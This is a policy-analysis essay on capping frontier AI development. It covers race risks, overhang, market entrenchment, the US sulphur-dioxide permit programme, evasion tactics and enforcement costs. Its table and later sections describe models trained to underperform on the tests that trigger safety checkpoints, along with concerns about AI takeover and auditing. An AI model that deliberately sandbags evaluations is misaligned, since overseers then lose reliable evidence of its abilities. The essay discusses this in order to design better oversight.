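A cap that slows careful developers in a race can change who builds a dangerous system first. Carlsmith illustrates this with two countries that could each build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). In his invented figures, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

A cap that stops only your country therefore raises the risk by 10 percentage points, while one that stops both lowers it by 40. If extinction is all that matters, the cap is worthwhile when the chance that the rival also holds back is above 20%. People who think a world run by the rival would be nearly as bad as extinction would need that chance to be much higher before they supported the cap.

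By Carlsmith's figures, a government that secretly breaks the agreement while its rival is holding back raises its own people's risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. A government that believed this would have good reason to comply, but one that thought the danger imaginary would see only the advantage of winning.

Delay carries risks even without a rival. Carlsmith assumes that dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war carry about a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe a year, and that safe superintelligence might greatly reduce it. On that assumption, a five-year delay would add at most half a percentage point of risk. Alexander is more pessimistic and puts the chance of catastrophe or severe social decline in the next century at over 50% if nobody ever builds advanced AI. That is about 0.7% a year, or 3.4 percentage points over five years, although much of this risk is of decline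 rather than extinction.

### Whether progress jumps when a cap ends

A cap might also raise total risk by holding back progress and then releasing it all at once. AI Impacts calls this potential jump an overhang, meaning how much leading developers could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to.

PauseAI quotes Belrose's calculation that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would be 16 times greater after a ten-year pause and 256 times greater after twenty years. At that rate, it would be about 2.3 times greater after three years. In the online discussion *Against argument from overhang risk*, a commenter estimated a 64-fold increase over three years by assuming three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. The commenter based that assumption on a comparison of two consumer chips, and it implies much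 faster growth than Belrose's trend.

According to AI Impacts, an overhang causes a jump only if the cap ends suddenly, because governments lift it or developers evade it, and progress can then catch up to where it would have been without the cap. If governments raise the cap slowly, there is no jump. If progress resumes at its old speed, a three-year pause leaves developers three years behind.

Suppose AI would advance one step a year without a cap. If a cap pauses progress for three years and developers then catch up completely in six months, they reach the third step six months later than they otherwise would. But researchers have about two months to study each step instead of a year. AI Impacts thinks this is a bad trade, because safety researchers' time is most valuable when models are close to being dangerous.

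Developers are unlikely to catch up completely after a pause, partly because they learn from each training run. A company would do better on a 10^28 FLOP run if it had completed a 10^27 FLOP run the year before. Paused companies would also have missed out on revenue and investment.

The danger is greater if the cap leaves developers with plenty of chips. The AI Futures Project's plan leaves about 5% of a company's compute for making models more capable, so suddenly ending the cap could increase the compute for that work twentyfold without any new hardware. After a ban on release alone, the public might see a jump in capabilities even though progress inside the companies had been smooth.

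AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies and found no good example of overhang. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly advanced between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War diverted industry to other work, and private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose rapidly for two years but did not quite return to the earlier trend.

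Progress in optical cables also paused and then caught up, but it paused because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, not because of an outside limit. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which gives no sign that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make.

A commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found signs of overhang in the US navy's tonnage between the world wars, and perhaps in Italy's, but not in the other great powers' fleets. Treaties limited warships in those years, so this is a closer comparison with an AI cap. But the approach of another war may explain the American growth just as well.

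AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom remove a ban completely. The recombinant DNA pause, for example, gave way to strict rules. A ban also reduces demand for whatever the technology depends on. AI developers are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so a cap on AI would probably slow chip improvement.

One reader replied to AI Impacts that most technologies progress through research into the technology itself, whereas AI progress may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The search is also weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest, because overhang could appear only in a technology whose progress was interrupted by an outside event and then allowed to resume. The search still gives good reason not to expect a jump as the normal result of a cap, but AI could be an exception.

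### Whether a freeze protects the leading companies

Smaller AI developers have a different objection, that a pause would entrench the leading companies. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR in September 2026 that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate the market. He estimated that his institute was about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most compute, money and customers.

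Both men work for competitors of the leading companies, but Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, was also worried, warning that smaller companies shut out of a market can only sell themselves to the dominant ones or close. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow development. A cap set by law would not depend on a private agreement like the one alleged.

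Whether a cap protects the leaders depends on what it limits. Suppose one company has 100 units of compute and another has 20. If each may use 5% of its compute to make models more capable, they can use 5 units and 1 unit, and the leader keeps its fivefold advantage. If each may use at most 10 units for this, the smaller company can match the leader. A freeze on all new models would preserve the existing gap in capability.

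One worry about a fixed ceiling is that it would use up the leaders' head start. PauseAI acknowledges that many less safety-minded companies might catch up during a pause. It proposes keeping the pause in place until developers can prove that AI is safe, so that the companies that had caught up could not go on to build unsafe systems. But a longer pause would also give a hidden project more time to catch up.

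Carlsmith is most concerned about the concentration of political power, which he thinks could make some limits harmful overall. He worries less about domestic regulation because a regulator can approve or stop a project without running any AI itself, as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. The danger grows if governments merge AI development into a single project or if one country enforces a worldwide limit by military force.

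If a freeze entrenched the leading companies, authorities would have fewer companies to inspect and might find breaches more easily. But the companies left permanently behind would have less to lose by moving abroad or breaking the rules.

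## Design choices that reduce evasion

A cap's design partly determines how much evasion it produces. The United States capped sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1995, and the stations' owners almost always complied, even though cutting emissions cost them money.

### The American cap on sulphur dioxide

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In 1990 Congress limited the total that power stations could emit and told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to issue a fixed number of permits, each allowing one ton. A company that cut its emissions could sell its spare permits or save them for later years.

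The cap applied to 110 large, mostly coal-burning plants from 1995 and to nearly all sizeable fossil-fuel power stations from 2000. It eventually fell to 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power stations had emitted in 1980.

Monitors in the chimneys measured the gas continuously, and the EPA published the results. If a monitor failed, the operator had to fill the gap with an estimate that became less favourable the more data were missing. Operators therefore had a reason to keep their monitors working.

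For each ton a company emitted beyond the permits it held at the end of the year, it automatically owed $2,000, adjusted for inflation, and lost one of its permits for the next year. Permits usually sold for $100 to $200 before 2004. At a price of $150, the fine alone would deter a breach if the chance of detection was above 7.5%, and continuous monitoring made detection far more likely than that.

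In 1995 all 445 participating generating units complied, emitting 5.3 million tons, 39% less than their permits allowed. Compliance stayed close to 100% after that. Emissions from power stations fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2005 and 5.1 million in 2010. Rain in the north-eastern states also became less acidic, which supports the reported figures.

Complying was cheaper than many people had expected. Railway deregulation had made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, so sulphur emissions would have fallen somewhat without the cap. Later regulations caused part of the fall after 2005. Power stations are also hard to hide or move. The programme shows that a well-designed cap can work when companies would gain only modestly from exceeding it, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if cheating were worth billions.

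### What to measure, and where

The chimney monitors measured the harmful gas itself. Nobody can measure the danger of an AI model that directly, so AI proposals limit something related to it, such as the FLOP used in a training run. A developer with a better algorithm can then train a more dangerous model within the same limit.

The EPA's rule on missing data would be easier to copy. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company keep an account of every chip-hour it uses. Each entry would record the type of work, who ran it, and which chips, model and data they used. A regulator could count any chip-hour missing from the account as research. If a company had a 15% research allowance and could not explain 5% of its compute, it would have 10% left for declared research.

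Lawmakers must also decide where in the supply chain to place the limit. A limit on chip production would require inspections at only a few factories, but it would restrict every buyer, including hospitals as well as AI laboratories. A limit on research compute leaves other uses alone, but inspectors have to look inside companies to enforce it. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues combines the two approaches by tracking chips from the factory and then checking what their owners do with them. It also requires countries to find chips made before the treaty, because even a small share of the world's stock could be enough for a secret project.

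### Who is covered

Covering only the largest sources makes a cap cheaper to enforce, but companies can then move the activity to sources it doesn't cover. From 1995 to 1999, an American power company could have met the sulphur cap by generating less at a covered plant and more at an uncovered one. Congress anticipated this and made companies account for such shifts, in some cases by bringing the uncovered plant into the programme.

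Amodei would apply his proposed law only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A regulator would then have few companies to inspect, but a frontier company could pay a smaller one to do its research. To prevent this, the law could treat compute that a company rents or controls through others as the company's own.

An American law would still not cover China. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, partly because Chinese companies would have less American work to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* supports that reasoning, estimating that China is six to seven months behind now but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies.

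ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying public releases would probably preserve the lead, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer to learn from each new model. But it would not slow research inside American companies.

### Permits, disclosure and revision

Tradable permits can reduce the strongest motives to cheat. Suppose another hour of research compute is worth $7 above its ordinary cost to one AI company and $1 to another. If authorities detect 25% of breaches, the fine must be $28 to deter the first company. If companies can trade research permits at $4 an hour, neither gains more than $4 by cheating, and a fine of $16 deters both. However, the second company now has more reason to cheat, because it could hide an hour of research and sell the permit for that hour.

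Trading permits would also let one company buy most of them and run a very large project. This mattered less for sulphur dioxide, where the main aim was to reduce total emissions. If the largest AI project is the main danger, a regulator would have to limit how many permits each company could hold and stop companies from saving several years' permits for a single training run.

A cap works better if companies gain something by being open. The AI Futures Project's August plan relies on this in its requirement that companies spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research. A company that secretly used this share to make models more capable would have to publish the results, so its competitors would also benefit from its work. The group suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% of compute, in case companies misuse all of it, and raising it once the rules work.

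A regulator could also reduce fines for breaches that companies report themselves. If the fine fell by three-quarters, a company that had already broken the rule would expect to save money by confessing if it thought the chance of discovery was above 25%. The reduced fine would still have to exceed the gain from the breach, or companies could plan to breach the cap and confess afterwards. Whistleblowers also need protection, and IFP recommends that Congress provide it for those who report problems with automated AI research.

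Congress announced the sulphur limits years in advance, so companies had time to prepare. Later changes were less predictable. When the EPA adopted tighter rules in 2005, permit prices rose above $1,500, so the fine, then about $3,000, was only about twice the price of a permit. A regulator that tightens an AI cap may also need to raise the penalties for exceeding it.

An AI cap will need frequent revision, but people disagree about whether to lower or raise it. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year, a treaty that starts with a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to lower it to about 10^23 after two years to keep the same models out of reach. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests caps that rise at an adjustable rate, because nobody knows when a slowdown will be most useful. With the same efficiency gains, a cap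 that rose by 50% a year would let the effective size of the largest permitted training run grow 4.5-fold each year.

Scher and colleagues would keep their restrictions until the dangers were under control. They suggest conditions such as a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Relaxing the restrictions gradually would also avoid the sudden jump that AI Impacts warns about.

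### The AI proposals compared

Each of the main proposals invites a different kind of avoidance.

| Proposal | Likely avoidance | Check its authors propose |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training runs | Improve models without a larger run | Approve medium-sized runs and restrict research on algorithms |
| Research-compute cap | Label research as customer service or safety work | Audited compute accounts and whistleblower interviews |
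| Waiting period | Call a new model a minor update | Embedded evaluators |
| Rule tied to safety evidence | Hide abilities during tests or write superficial reports | Outside testing and embedded evaluators |
| Halt to data-centre building | Build abroad or put better chips into existing buildings | Define data centres by use as well as by power |

The training ceiling works only as long as capable models require large training runs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind most current language models), cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. Another such invention could weaken the ceiling before the parties had time to lower it. Inspectors would therefore check that developers of medium-sized models used only methods on an approved list. A new method would be a sign that somebody had done prohibited research.

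The research-compute cap depends on honest accounting. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic accounting would not withstand a determined effort to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a 15% cap might really use 21% for research, 40% more than allowed. Auditors would also have to decide which research makes models more capable, which can be hard because the same experiment can improve both safety and performance.

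Under a waiting period, companies and regulators would argue about which models counted as new. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, as quoted by Häggström, applies to models that advance "the frontier of capabilities". A less careful company could split one large advance into several small updates and claim that none qualified. Diario TI reports that Amodei's proposed law would exempt safety work, so a company might describe ordinary research as safety research.

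The AI Futures Project would enforce a similar rule by having auditors examine what each model was doing, and would drop the safety exemption if it proved too easy to exploit. Dean and Larsen note that compute accounts could also help, since they record which model each job used.

A rule tied to safety evidence comes closest to the purpose of a cap. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes checkpoints that Amodei favours. Once a model reached a certain level of ability, its developer would have to show that it had specific safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. This would give companies a reason to make models safer, whereas a fixed quota treats careful and careless companies alike.

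Judgements about safety are harder to check than chip-hours. A company could train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger a checkpoint. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and searching the company's research records. Mowshowitz doubts that lawmakers can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. He also says AI companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

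Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a ban would need a way to predict which training runs might produce a prohibited system, because testing a system after training could be too late. Scher and colleagues think there is no reliable way to do this, which is one reason they prefer a low ceiling on training.

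A halt to building data centres would be easy to check because large construction sites are visible. But it would not limit how companies used the chips they already had or how many new ones they installed in existing buildings. A company could also move chips from serving customers to research. A halt would address residents' concerns about electricity and water more than concerns about dangerous models. IFP objects that it would slow research and prevent people from using new computing capacity to solve other problems.

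### The dispute between Amodei and the AI Futures Project

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. In November, he proposed a 60- to 90-day waiting period, which Lifland called a good first step but far from enough.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he rejects a pause. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants an immediate pause in AI research and a serious attempt to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

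Amodei and Lifland also prefer different limits. According to Diario TI, rather than cap compute, Amodei would block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. A government agency would set the levels, and his essay gives no figures for them. Lifland prefers a cap on research compute, although he also supports waiting periods and would make them longer.

| Projected median delay | 60- to 90-day wait | 14-day wait |
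|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | About 2 weeks |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | About 4 weeks |

These figures are projections from the AI Futures Project's own model. For the longer wait, Lifland assumed the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement in a model, which he calls generous. The 14-day figures are based on the wait continuing throughout the period of rapid progress. He stresses the results are highly uncertain. If companies avoided the rule by calling new models minor updates, the real delays would be shorter.

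A wait does not stop research, because staff can keep using the previous model. Häggström imagines that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models would be enough to reach a dangerous level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days if all research stopped each time, and less if it continued with older models.

The wait would matter more if new models greatly sped up research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

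A research cap might cause a longer delay. Larsen and Dean (2026), in a blog version of their proposal, roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve their successors at a rapidly increasing speed. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they would use it to set up a more lasting agreement.

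A simple calculation gives a similar figure. In the example, a company spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable. Capping that share at 15% would cut the compute for this work to less than a quarter of its former level. If the company's total compute grew fourfold a year, its research compute would return to the old level in just over a year. The calculation ignores the effect of fewer experiments on algorithmic progress, and compute growth might also slow if investors expected less progress.

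*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a different model, in which halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The model assumes that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments, so it excludes the possibility that AI researchers could keep speeding up progress through better software alone.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project rate caps as "similarly good or slightly better" compared with waiting periods, but say they may change their minds. A cap slows research at once, while a waiting period has more effect later, when AI systems do more of the work. They would combine the two if politics allowed, and otherwise support whichever was much more feasible.

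No one has tested either side's estimates in practice, and both sides have commitments that may influence them. Amodei runs a company that a compute cap would restrict, and the AI Futures Project already favoured a pause. A cap that slowed progress more would probably need stricter enforcement, because a company that could gain a year by cheating would have a stronger motive than one that could gain two months.

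### The cost of enforcement to liberty

Strict enforcement could give governments powers they might abuse. Inspecting an AI company can reveal more private information than monitoring a chimney, because the company's records can include its customers' conversations and its employees' unpublished ideas. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that devices copying network traffic could threaten users' privacy. It suggests using AI systems as auditors, because inspectors could erase an auditor's memory after each check.

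Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse their treaty's central data centres and its monitoring of researchers. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company could build superintelligence with little public oversight and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They propose international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts some nuclear research.

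The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If it is decades away or impossible, the treaty would impose surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might never occur. The treaty's safeguards would also do little in a country whose courts could not enforce them.

Restrictions on research are especially intrusive because inspectors would have to find out what scientists were working on. Scher and colleagues dislike these restrictions but fear that better algorithms would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous. Governments might then have to monitor everyone's computers, which they consider morally undesirable even if possible. They would rather monitor the relatively few people who can do the research. Carlsmith is much more worried about the surveillance needed to stop nearly all secret work on algorithms.

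The type of limit also affects how easily officials can abuse it. The AI Futures Project argues that a government could not use an equal percentage cap to single out a company it disliked. An official could still take a bribe to ignore a breach, but compute records would make that easier to prove than bias in a judgement about safety. Amodei's preferred rule, which ties progress to safety evidence, therefore needs stronger protection against political interference.

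IFP advises against regulatory systems likely to be misused, and favours preparations that would be useful even if automated AI research proved less dangerous than expected. One such preparation is building a data centre where outsiders can verify what the chips are doing. Engineers could use it to find out how much inspectors can learn without reading private data, before a government has to decide how much access to demand.
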